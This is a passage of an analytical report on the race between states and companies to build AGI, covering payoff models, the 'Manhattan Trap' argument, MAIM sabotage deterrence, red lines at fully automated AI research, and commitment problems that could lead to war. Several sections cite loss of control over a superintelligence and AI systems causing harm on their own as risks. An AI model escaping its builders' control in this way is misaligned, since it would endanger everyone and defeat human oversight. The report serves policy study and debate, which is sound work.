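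In a second version, the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives, and earn returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. If one hurries, the other can now punish it by hurrying in every later round. Suppose that AGI is worth the same as before, the shared cost is 1, and each country earns 1 per round if both are steady and 0.5 if both hurry. A country that hurries alone earns 1.5. A single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, but when the choice is repeated, the threat of punishment keeps both countries steady if the chance of AGI arriving in any given round is below one half. Above that, the game is likely to end before the punishment does the cheat much harm.

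The report assumes that AGI is equally likely to arrive in every round. If governments instead came to think that AGI was close, years of restraint could break down when it mattered most. Punishment also works only if each side can tell that the other has accelerated.

### Why the case for racing may defeat itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two assumptions behind racing to build artificial superintelligence (ASI) and show where they lead. One is that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, which they think would require a sudden leap in military power. The other is that governments are rational, put their own survival first, and understand what ASI could do. Katzke and Futerman argue that such governments should fear the race itself.

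If one state's ASI would leave its rivals defenceless, those rivals have reason to launch a preventive attack. Katzke and Futerman see three ways a state could race without a serious risk of war, but each has a flaw. Rivals might not realise what ASI means, but then the state would have nobody to race against. The state might keep its project secret, but its data centres, power use and supply chains would probably reveal it. Rivals might hold off because they still hoped to win, but then the race would be so close that the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

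The next danger is losing control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they argue that it would be both worse and more likely if AI could give a state a decisive edge. A system that could defeat any army would be the worst kind to lose control of. It would also have to improve extremely fast to get so far ahead of every rival's AI, which would leave its builders little time to work out how to control it.

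Even a state that won the race and kept control of its AI might not like the result. One company, a project leader or part of the security services might be in charge of the AI. They would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, and could stage a coup far more easily. An American race to protect liberal democracy might therefore end democracy in the United States.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that an ASI race is a *trust dilemma* rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers mutual restraint to racing alone, but would rather race than be left behind. The danger of racing can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, as an illustrative example shows. The right-hand column assumes that any race, whether one or both states take part, has a 40% chance of ending in a disaster worth −5 to each.

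| What happens | Value to a state if no race ends in disaster | Value with a 40% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| The state races alone | 5 | 1 |
| Both race | 1 | −1.4 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | −2 |

Without the risk of disaster, each state races, because racing brings 5 instead of 3 if its rival holds back and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both end up with 1, although they could have had 3 if both had held back. With a 40% risk of a disaster worth −5, racing alone is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−5) = 1. A state that trusts its rival to hold back now does better to hold back too, since that brings 3, but a state that expects its rival to race still does better to race, because −1.4 is better than −2.

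On these figures, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 23% likely to do the same. This supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that inspections of a rival's compliance could work even if they were far from perfect. But the threshold depends heavily on the risk of disaster. With a 25% risk, a state would have to be more than 60% confident that its rival would hold back. With a risk below 20%, racing would be the better choice even if the rival were certain to hold back.

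Both governments also have to take the danger seriously, because one that doesn't can start a race by itself. If one government thinks the chance of disaster is 10%, it values racing alone at 4 and neither side racing at 3, so it races whatever its rival does. The other may believe the risk is 40% and consider a race reckless, but once it sees that its rival will race, its best reply is to race too.

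*The Manhattan Trap* gives an example in which a worried government also goes ahead. American leaders think they have a 10% chance of losing control of an ASI they build, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if they hold back. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, which is maximum enmity in Armstrong's model, they will choose the 10% risk. The decision would change if they thought China less than 10% likely to build ASI, which is why Katzke and Futerman stress trust and verification.

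The table also uses the same chance of disaster for one racer as for two, though a lone racer might be more careful because it has no competitor. If the chance of disaster were 10% with one racer and 40% with two, racing alone would be worth 4 and being left behind −0.5. Each state would then want to race against a cautious rival but hold back against a determined one. In this game, known as *chicken*, each side tries to convince the other that it will never stop. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their results could change if a second racer added to the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race, partly because human extinction may be much worse than the rival's victory.

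Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and being left behind 0. They argue that a race is more dangerous and a decisive edge less likely than advocates of racing suppose, so they lower the value of racing alone to 3 and of mutual racing to 1. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is strictly correct, because racing and restraint are now worth the same if the rival holds back. But racing is still better if the rival races, so a state with any doubt about its rival would still do better to race. They warn readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers, and their case also depends on the argument that a state that races makes its rival more likely to race, while one that holds back can use deterrence or offers of cooperation to keep its rival from racing.

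Another RAND analysis, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also adds risks such as misuse and misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) to a game-theory model of AGI competition. Root finds that letting these risks accumulate could create conditions for cooperation.

Katzke and Futerman's argument is strong against people who believe that ASI would give its owner a decisive edge and that rival governments know this. It has less force against a government that only wants a stronger economy and better technology than its rivals. They accept this, noting that a state might gain from AGI by spreading it through its economy without developing it first. Their argument also would not sway leaders who believed in the decisive edge but not in the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says that policymakers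 may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Leaders who did so consistently would have no reason to race for it, but leaders might instead ignore scientists' warnings about control and still believe company executives who promise dominance.

### Whether a faster race would be safer

The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks a faster race to AGI could reduce the risk of miscalculation. According to the editors' summary of her chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, she sees the main danger in a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states are unsure what their rivals can do or intend to do. States are most likely to miscalculate during this period, although they have ways to manage the risk. A faster and more transparent race could give everyone similar expectations and a shared understanding of the dangers. Once AGI exists, it might also help governments predict events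 and avoid misunderstandings.

Miles Brundage argues the opposite in the same volume. He thinks competition leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security, and that this is already visible in the commercial sector. As AI becomes more capable, the consequences could grow from faulty consumer products to catastrophic security failures. In 2025, he forecast that AI would be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027, and that it would make cyberattacks and biological weapons much easier to develop.

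Kreps's argument requires both speed and transparency. But a state that expects to gain a decisive edge has good reason to hide how close it is, both to prevent theft and to avoid an attack. The volume's editors raise this problem when they ask whether competitive pressure makes transparency less likely. Transparency also has a drawback in Armstrong's model, where a leader that can see a rival close behind takes fewer precautions. Kreps is more convincing about mistaken fears. If a government wrongly believed that its rival was months from superintelligence, openness could prevent a panic, regardless of the speed of development.

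Faster development also leaves less time for safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if progress runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study AI at each level of capability before a stronger system replaces it. The best objection, which they also present, is that slowing everything down might slow safety work too, because safety researchers may need advanced systems to study and AI may eventually do much of the research. But a state would gain little from better systems to study if competition forced it to move on before anyone had studied them.

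Frelinger and Mueller propose an alternative to both Kreps's speed and Brundage's caution. The United States would work to make AI infrastructure more resilient and to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that it could avoid a strategic disaster however AGI developed. It would not try to win the race or to limit the pace of progress. In the payoff table, such preparation would make being left behind less harmful, and so reduce the fear that pushes a state to race.

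### What Washington is doing

Under Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition, a state is racing to AGI only if its decisions about the most advanced AI serve mainly to reach AGI before anyone else, so wanting to lead in AI is not enough. Two signs of racing in a government's conduct would be refusing to slow down its own developers and trying to slow its competitors.

American officials have called for a race. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. But the recommendation was not binding, and at the end of that year Katzke and Futerman found that it had not yet had much influence on military or industrial policy. They also found that most American politicians wanted a general technological lead over China.

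The language later entered official policy. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote it, calls victory "imperative" for the United States and its allies. On slowing its own developers, the Trump administration talks as a government in a race would. It has promised to remove regulatory barriers it considers unnecessary. When calls for a slowdown grew louder in September 2026, President Trump played them down and said that the United States was "leading China, and all others" and would continue to do so.

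Its treatment of competitors is less consistent. Successive administrations have restricted exports of advanced technology, as a racing state would. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that the government has also repeatedly loosened controls on AI chips, and has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government convinced that a few months could decide the future would be unlikely to let its rival buy the hardware for training AI. It might do so if it cared more about sales or hoped to keep Chinese companies dependent on American products. Either motive suggests ordinary economic competition more than a race for a decisive edge.

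The same paper reports that in early 2025 the administration's cost-cutting drive led to the dismissal of most federal employees working on AI, including those working on safety. A government planning its own crash programme would have wanted to keep its AI specialists, though having fewer safety staff might have suited it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum found other signs in 2025 that no AGI race had begun. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers moved freely between laboratories and countries, and anyone could download many of the leading models. Some of this could change quickly, particularly government spending. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published more than a year later, still finds nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

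### Whether China is racing

The evidence that China's government is racing is weaker still. Abraham and colleagues cite signs that the United States may be concentrating on the most advanced models while China puts more emphasis on spreading and using AI once someone has developed it. A government with that priority could gain a great deal from using AI in its factories, hospitals and offices, even if it wasn't first to AGI. In RAND's model, it would be trying to increase the value of coming second.

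Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks and governance of AI, examined China's public statements, investment and concentration of resources and found no support for the view that China is racing the United States to AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes him as saying that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The paper adds that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, and compares this with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. It acknowledges that some people who tell this story probably believe it.

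Public evidence cannot rule out a secret Chinese programme. But given Katzke and Futerman's point about data centres and power supplies, a project large enough to reach ASI would be difficult to hide, so the lack of visible signs is meaningful evidence. It is better evidence of what China is building now than of what its leaders intend, and their intentions may change. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, considers it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep and extend its advantage indefinitely. If China's leaders came to agree, an emphasis on applications would no longer look like a safe choice.

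### Companies are already racing

The race is much easier to see among companies. Amadori and colleagues list several firms that openly aim for superintelligence, including Meta in the United States and Alibaba in China. According to Abraham and colleagues, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin urged the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI. A company can feel pressure to race even if its government has no such goal, since its nearest competitor may be a few miles away. The ambitions of Meta and Alibaba are therefore limited evidence of what the US and Chinese governments want.

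There are also signs of the trade-off between safety and speed that Armstrong's model describes. OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control superintelligence and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024 and reportedly never delivered the promised share. The model would predict this, but it does not prove that competition was the cause, because companies close teams for many reasons.

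RAND's model treats each country as a single player whose government sets the pace for its companies, but American companies chose their own pace while the government debated whether to intervene. Two governments could therefore both prefer restraint and still fail to stop a race if they did not control their own firms. The companies' independence also affects Armstrong's result on the number of teams, because two countries may contain five or six serious competitors.

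Companies can also use the idea of a race between states for their own purposes. OpenAI has opposed certain regulations, such as rules on using copyrighted material, by arguing that they would harm the United States in its race with China. In August 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", which are the two aims in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition of racing. Such a policy would spare Meta from regulation and hold back its Chinese competitors, so it would benefit the company whether or not China was racing.

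Such talk can still influence governments abroad. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China, even if it is not racing now, may feel compelled to race if the American story becomes widely accepted. Chinese officials cannot easily tell whether an American promise to win is a slogan for voters, a favour to industry or an actual plan. In RAND's model and in *The Manhattan Trap*, a state that concludes its rival is racing does best to race too.

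## How the threat of sabotage is supposed to hold states back

A state that believes its rival is racing can threaten to sabotage the rival's project instead of racing too. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that the leading AI powers can already make this threat, because the largest AI projects are easy to spy on and damage. In their view, this form of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), does not need a treaty. Governments only have to recognise that rivals could disable any bid for dominance before it succeeded.

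### From detection to attack

Suppose Chinese intelligence agencies learn that an American laboratory is about to automate its AI research fully. China's leaders must judge whether the project threatens their country's survival. Hendrycks and colleagues give two reasons it might. The United States could keep control of a superintelligence and use it to dominate China, or it could lose control, which would endanger everyone. China's leaders could want to stop the project without deciding which outcome was more likely.

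Beijing would next tell Washington what work it would not tolerate and how it might respond. If the work continued, China would climb an *escalation ladder*, a series of increasingly severe measures. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder that begins with espionage, continues through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres, and ends with wider hostilities, including threats against assets unrelated to AI. They think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. They also say they are not calling for attacks, and compare their paper to Cold War studies of mutual assured destruction, which analysed the nuclear standoff without recommending nuclear war.

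Escalating gradually has two advantages, according to *Refining MAIM* (2025) by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. The developer gets a chance to back down, and the attacker can find out whether mild measures are enough before trying harsher ones.

Covert sabotage does not fit easily into this scheme. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that large training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so a developer might mistake sabotage for bad luck. That would protect the saboteur from reprisals, but the developer would receive no warning. A saboteur that wanted the lower rungs to serve as a warning would have to give up some secrecy.

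Supporters of MAIM see the standoff as temporary. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, it should hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to a form of deterrence they can verify better. In the original paper's scenario, the standoff might end as AI makes countries richer and relations improve. The powers would jointly supervise a slow automation of AI research, accept very little risk, and agree in advance how to share the benefits.

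### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Under mutual assured destruction, the prospect of retaliation discourages a nuclear attack, even though retaliating would save nobody. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a rival tries to sabotage a dangerous AI project before it causes harm. The state developing the AI holds back because it expects rivals to wreck its project.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that MAIM lacks several features of nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can see it coming, knows who launched it, and will have enough surviving weapons for a devastating reply. But AI development is gradual and partly hidden, and an attack on it might fail or leave no clear trace of the attacker.

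Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this is the wrong standard. A saboteur does not need weapons that can survive a first strike, because it isn't retaliating for one. The developer doesn't need to know who would sabotage its project either, since the risk of losing it is a reason for caution whoever the attacker is.

MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in what governments must do in ordinary times. A nuclear power can leave its missiles in their silos unless someone launches an attack, but a government practising MAIM has to keep deciding whether its rival's research has gone too far. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that this reverses Cold War logic. Peace then depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the accepted way to preserve the balance. In an earlier essay, Mazarr and his RAND colleagues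 Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

The proponents of MAIM do borrow one idea from the Cold War, that each side should stay vulnerable. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences so that neither could hope to escape retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to reach similar understandings not to fortify their data centres. They also advise building the centres far from cities, so that an attack would endanger fewer people.

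### The developer's calculation

An illustrative calculation shows how likely sabotage would have to be before it deterred anyone. Suppose a decisive edge is worth 100 to a state, and its project has a 30% chance of achieving one if nobody interferes. The project costs 5, and giving it up is worth 0. If *q* is the chance that a rival sabotages the project and ends it, the project is worth

(1 − *q*) × 0.3 × 100 − 5 = 25 − 30*q*.

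This is positive as long as *q* is below 25/30, or about 83%. A state that went only by expected value would therefore start the project even if it thought sabotage was more likely than not. At a 60% chance of sabotage, the project's expected value would still be 7.

Even a credible threat of sabotage might fail to deter a state, because sabotage would leave it only slightly worse off than holding back. A state that gives up its project ends with 0, and one that loses its project to sabotage ends with −5. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr made this objection in general terms, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. They argued that halting a programme is essentially as bad for a state as having a rival destroy it, since the state loses the programme either way.

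The threat is stronger if sabotage also causes other losses, such as damage to other industries. With an extra penalty of 20, the project is worth 25 − 50*q*, and the threshold falls to 50%. The table lists the thresholds for several versions of the example.

| Prize | Cost of the project | Extra penalty if sabotaged | The state starts unless the chance of sabotage exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0 | 83% |
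| 100 | 5 | 20 | 50% |
| 100 | 15 | 0 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 20 | 92% |

The last two rows illustrate a problem MIRI raises. Supporters of MAIM describe the prize as permanent dominance over every rival, but the larger the prize, the less a threat to one project matters. With a prize of 1,000, the penalty would have to be 290 to bring the threshold back down to 50%. A rival could threaten a loss that large only by targeting things other than the project. It would then be relying on punishment as well as denial, which MIRI considers much more likely to lead to a war neither side can control.

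Leaders may be more cautious than this arithmetic suggests. MIRI notes that governments often avoid risks, and might refuse a gamble with a good average return if they thought they would probably lose a huge investment or start a crisis. But fear of a rival makes the gamble more attractive. The example assumes that a state loses nothing by giving up. If its rival might then win, success is worth more than the prize itself, because it also keeps the rival from winning. Restraint is therefore easier when the rival's project is equally vulnerable to sabotage.

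Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can help even if a state insists on racing. The state would have to divert money from research to protection. If rivals threatened the most dangerous methods in particular, it might choose safer ones. And if it fortified its laboratories and refused all talks, other governments would have clear evidence of its intentions and could justify stronger measures.

In the third row of the table, protection adds 10 to the cost and the threshold falls to 50%, just as it does with a penalty of 20. But protection also makes sabotage less likely to succeed. In this example, the developer gains from buying it if it reduces the chance of sabotage by more than 33 percentage points. The threat of sabotage could therefore lead to the fortified projects that proponents of MAIM most want to avoid.

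### Whether sabotage would stop a project or delay it

The calculation assumes that successful sabotage ends the project, but MIRI expects most sabotage only to slow it down. Developers monitor their training runs closely and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have reached. An attack on AI hardware would have to work on different types of equipment in many places, and operators could switch off the power once they noticed it.

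Abecassis also draws on two exercises in which players act out a race to superintelligence. The American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept making progress, but more slowly. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted development. He acknowledges that the sample is small, and the results of any such game depend partly on what its designers assume about sabotage.

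A threat only to delay a project is a weak deterrent. In the illustrative example, if sabotage halves the chance of success from 30% to 15% instead of ending the project, the project is worth 10 even when the developer is certain that sabotage will occur.

Hendrycks and Khoja think saboteurs could do more. The most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that developers cannot easily move them underground. Most laboratories have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. The original paper estimates that burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars.

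Mazarr and his colleagues objected that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. How much this matters depends on how many sites a project needs. One enormous training centre would be a much easier target than a hundred smaller ones working together. Oscar Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, his review of the debate, that computing power is still highly concentrated, but that a determined developer might continue in protected underground sites or spread its training across several locations.

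A delay could greatly help the saboteur even if it didn't deter the developer. A state that was six months behind could draw roughly level by slowing the leader by six months. Delaney therefore counts MAIM as having happened if it slows AI development by at least six months. But the two sides would then be obstructing each other while still trying to build superintelligence, whereas the original claim was that states would not try.

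### Seeing the project in time

A rival can interfere with a project only if it knows the project exists and understands what it is for. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that governments could do this reliably. They can track chips and watch data centres going up, but progress also comes from better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data, which are much harder to see. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which cost considerably less to develop than leading American models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

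Intelligence agencies could overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was close to superintelligence, when it was preparing a national cloud computing service. Or they might overlook an important new design and learn about it only after China had gained a decisive edge.

Arnold gives three more reasons to expect such mistakes. Progress may come in bursts that are over before anyone can respond. Work on advanced AI takes place in many laboratories, including at least a dozen in the United States. A spy who can monitor a project can often steal from it too, so the victim may treat surveillance as an attempt to win the race. Each government would also have reason to spread false information to make its own programme look less advanced.

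Even fairly good intelligence could produce many false alarms. Suppose that ten out of 100 large AI projects are bids for dominance, and that analysts identify 90% of the bids but also flag 10% of the harmless projects. They would then flag nine bids and nine harmless projects, so half of any attacks would hit the wrong target.

Such errors also weaken deterrence, which depends on how much safer a developer would be if it gave up the dangerous work. In this example, giving it up would cut the risk of attack from 90% to 10%. If poor intelligence made those figures 60% and 40%, the risk would fall by only 20 percentage points, and the developer might see little point in restraint.

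Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that states would fear hidden projects even if no one had proposed MAIM, and that clear signals and mutual inspection would make mistakes less likely. They are right that MAIM did not create the uncertainty, but it does affect how governments respond to it. If governments come to see sabotage as the normal response to a dangerous project, they are more likely to act on a false alarm.

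Hendrycks and colleagues write that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI points out that this is circular, because a state cannot convincingly threaten to punish a violation that it needs inspections to detect. The state might instead threaten its rival's other assets until the rival opened its laboratories, but MIRI warns that governments tend to resist such blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja expect inspection to develop more gradually, as governments that can already spy on and damage each other's projects look for a safer arrangement.

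### Full automation as a red line

A *red line* is an act that a state says will trigger a response. Hendrycks and Khoja propose making fully automated AI research a red line, and say a clear violation would be a huge fleet of AIs engineering the next generation entirely by themselves. In an online post that MIRI quotes, Hendrycks wrote that this process would probably take months and that outsiders could detect and disrupt it.

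MIRI's main objection is that a rival who waits until this point would have almost no time to act. If the process took only days or weeks, the developer might have a superintelligence before foreign leaders had agreed on what was happening. Mazarr adds that a state might be able to prevent the attack if it reached superintelligence first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections, superintelligence comes months or years after full automation. If that proved too optimistic, they say, inspections could help states enforce a limit at an earlier stage.

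A developer could also approach the line in small steps, none of which seems serious enough to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this "salami slicing", and MIRI thinks AI research is well suited to it. AI systems speed up researchers' work gradually, and a model built for ordinary programming will usually be better at AI research too. Developers can also improve a model considerably after its main training, in ways they cannot fully predict.

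The AI laboratories' own figures for 2026 support this objection. They show automation advancing gradually, with no sharp threshold that a foreign government could use as a trigger for sabotage.

A simplified calculation shows why the last step to full automation may not be the important one. Suppose that AI does a share *s* of the research almost instantly, and people do the rest at their old pace. The work then takes 1 − *s* as long as before, so it goes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. Progress is twice as fast when AI does half the work, five times as fast at 80%, and ten times at 90%.

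Hendrycks and colleagues use a tenfold acceleration as their example of a dangerous feedback loop, because it would fit a decade of AI development into a year. In this calculation, a laboratory would reach that speed while people still did a tenth of the work, so its research would not be fully automated and it would not have crossed the red line. It could also keep a few employees to approve the machines' decisions, and foreign spies would struggle to tell whether those employees were directing the research or only approving it.

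By the same calculation, research speeds up by about an eighth when AI's share of the work rises from 10% to 20%, but its speed doubles when the share rises from 80% to 90%. A steady increase in automation could therefore lead to a sudden acceleration near the end. Limited computing power might slow this acceleration, since researchers need computers to test their ideas, however quickly they come up with them.

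Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence does not require precise red lines. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has brought down the American power grid. Courts also enforce vague legal terms such as "reasonable". But Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a line can be too vague, and say that a threat to attack anyone who reached "AGI" would not work.

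A vague line could make a cautious developer stay further away from it. But automated research might never produce an event that both governments recognised as the moment to stop, whereas everyone notices a national blackout, and a judge can decide afterwards whether someone acted reasonably. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that the two governments could clarify the line through regular talks and, if those failed, through mild acts of sabotage. The talks would have to begin well before either side was close to the line.

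MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Foreign governments could observe these more easily and would have longer to react. But such a line would also delay useful kinds of AI, whereas MAIM is supposed to let ordinary development continue.

### Political will and attribution

Governments currently treat AI training as legitimate and a missile strike on a data centre as an outrage. Wildeford and Delaney argue that MAIM would require them to change both views. Governments would also have to be very confident that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive edge, since they would be risking war to stop its development.

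In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence services already spy on foreign AI developers, and that cyber commands prepare attacks on rivals' technology even when little is at stake. They add that ideas about acceptable behaviour should change as officials come to understand superintelligence, since few people in 1930 could have imagined that peace would one day depend on mutual assured destruction. These points are convincing for spying and cyberattacks, but less so for physical strikes, which a government that spies routinely might still refuse to order.

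Exercises at RAND provide some evidence of how beliefs affect political will. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive American response. Carrying it out would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures, so a state whose leaders wanted to act could still respond too slowly.

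Wildeford and Delaney also worry about *attribution*, or identifying the attacker. Advanced AI could imitate the methods of another country's hackers, so the victim might not know whom to blame. As Hendrycks and Khoja say, anonymous sabotage can still stop a project. But a developer cannot negotiate with an unknown saboteur and might retaliate against the wrong country.

If the developer identified the saboteur, it might hit back hard. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might then prefer risking American dominance to attacking an American project. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same American threat to show that deterrence can work without precise red lines. But if that threat works, it may also deter the cyberattacks that MAIM depends on.

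The United States could build on this by promising severe retaliation, protecting its laboratories and hiding its progress. Wildeford and Delaney call such a policy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear agreements. They add that American leaders might reject a settlement even if it was in their interest, because voters would see it as giving in to blackmail.

Delaney quantifies his doubts, starting with a probability of about 70% that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay American development by at least six months through cyberattacks or stronger measures. If China did that, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25% for the whole sequence. These are one analyst's judgements, but they show how a forecast can be unlikely even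 when each step in it is likely.

### Alternatives that rely on resilience

Several RAND authors would rather help states survive a rival's progress than have them threaten to stop it. Under Mazarr's proposal, "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and would share enough about their own to make the promise more believable. The United States would also improve its intelligence about foreign AI and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Above all, it would protect its AI industry by dispersing, defending and duplicating important facilities, and prepare the rest of society for cyberattacks and other emergencies.

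The proposal depends on Mazarr's view that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. New scientific ideas would still need testing, and factories would still have to make new products, so no state would gain dominance over the others at a single moment. He expects a series of separate dangers, such as terrorists using AI to design a disease or AI systems causing harm on their own. Bombing a rival's data centres would do little about most of these. Mazarr admits that leaders might behave differently if one clear threshold did appear, and that the two governments trust each other too little for promises to be enough.

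Frelinger and Mueller propose "AGI Rideout", a plan for resilient AI infrastructure and defences against AI-enabled weapons. The plan is inspired by the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. The United States would aim to deter conflict without interrupting its own technological progress, and to leave its leaders as many options as possible once advanced AI existed.

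Protecting AI infrastructure conflicts with MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to stay vulnerable, because a state that could protect its project could also bid for dominance. To Beijing, an American programme that nobody could disable might look like preparation for such a bid, even if Washington only wanted to be safe from attack. Mazarr tries to reduce this fear by combining protection with promises and openness, but the more a state reveals about its facilities, the easier they are to attack.

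Protecting the rest of society, by contrast, reduces the prize for a rival. If a country can withstand cyberattacks, counter new weapons and keep its nuclear deterrent, a rival gains less from reaching superintelligence first. In the illustrative calculation, with no extra penalty, if the prize falls from 100 to 20, a sabotage risk above 17% is enough to deter the developer, down from 83%.

Such protection may also be worth having for other reasons. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) compares AI competition to a marathon in which countries try to accumulate the benefits of AI while limiting the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption. A resilient country would do better in that contest even if superintelligence never arrived. But if one state did suddenly leap ahead, its rivals would have to defend against weapons designed by a far more capable AI, and they might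 not have time to develop countermeasures.

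## When a state would attack a rival's AI programme

A government that cannot keep pace with a rival's AI, and doubts that threats will restrain the rival, may consider attacking while it still can. War is a strange choice for a rational government because it destroys things the two sides could have divided. A state with an 80% chance of winning could instead ask for about 80% of whatever is in dispute, and both sides would avoid the losses of fighting.

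James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) examines why rational states might fight. They may misjudge each other because each hides how strong or determined it is, or they may be unable to make a bargain that both will keep. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, claims that both problems, especially the difficulty of keeping bargains, create a significant risk of war in the period before one state develops superintelligence.

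### Why generous terms may not buy peace

Suppose that AI is about to make the United States far stronger than China. Washington could offer Beijing generous terms today, but once it was stronger it could break the agreement, and China would be too weak to enforce it. Chinese leaders who expected this might prefer to fight now. Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*, in which both sides would gain from an agreement but at least one cannot bind itself to keep it.

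Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, uses the analogy of a contract dispute. The parties will prefer arbitration to an expensive lawsuit only if the loser has to accept the result, and no court could make great powers do that.

Powell shows that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more than the *bargaining surplus*, which is what remains of the disputed benefits after each side has received as much as it could expect from fighting. The surplus exists because peace avoids the damage of war, so it is smaller when war would do less damage. He finds the same mechanism in Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's work on coups. A slump gives a rich elite a brief chance to overthrow a government of the poor, and the elite may take it because it expects the government to break any promise of low taxes once the economy recovers.

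### A worked example

In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell analyses a case in which the rising state makes all the offers. A simplified version shows when the declining state would attack.

Two states divide a prize worth 1 every year, such as trade or influence over a region. The declining state would win a war with probability *p* this year and *p*′ next year. War costs it *c*, and the winner takes the whole prize in every later year as well. The number *d*, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the state gives to next year compared with this year. The declining state attacks if

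*p*/(1 − *d*) − *c* > 1 + *d* × max(0, *p*′/(1 − *d*) − *c*).

The left side is the value of going to war now, and the right side is the most the declining state can get from peace. The rising state can hand over all of this year's prize, which is worth 1. From next year it will concede only what it must to prevent a war, which is nothing if the declining state could no longer gain by fighting.

In the following cases, *p* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.9, so the prize for all years together is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

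| Chance of winning next year | Cost of war | Value of war now | Most that peace offers | What the declining state does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
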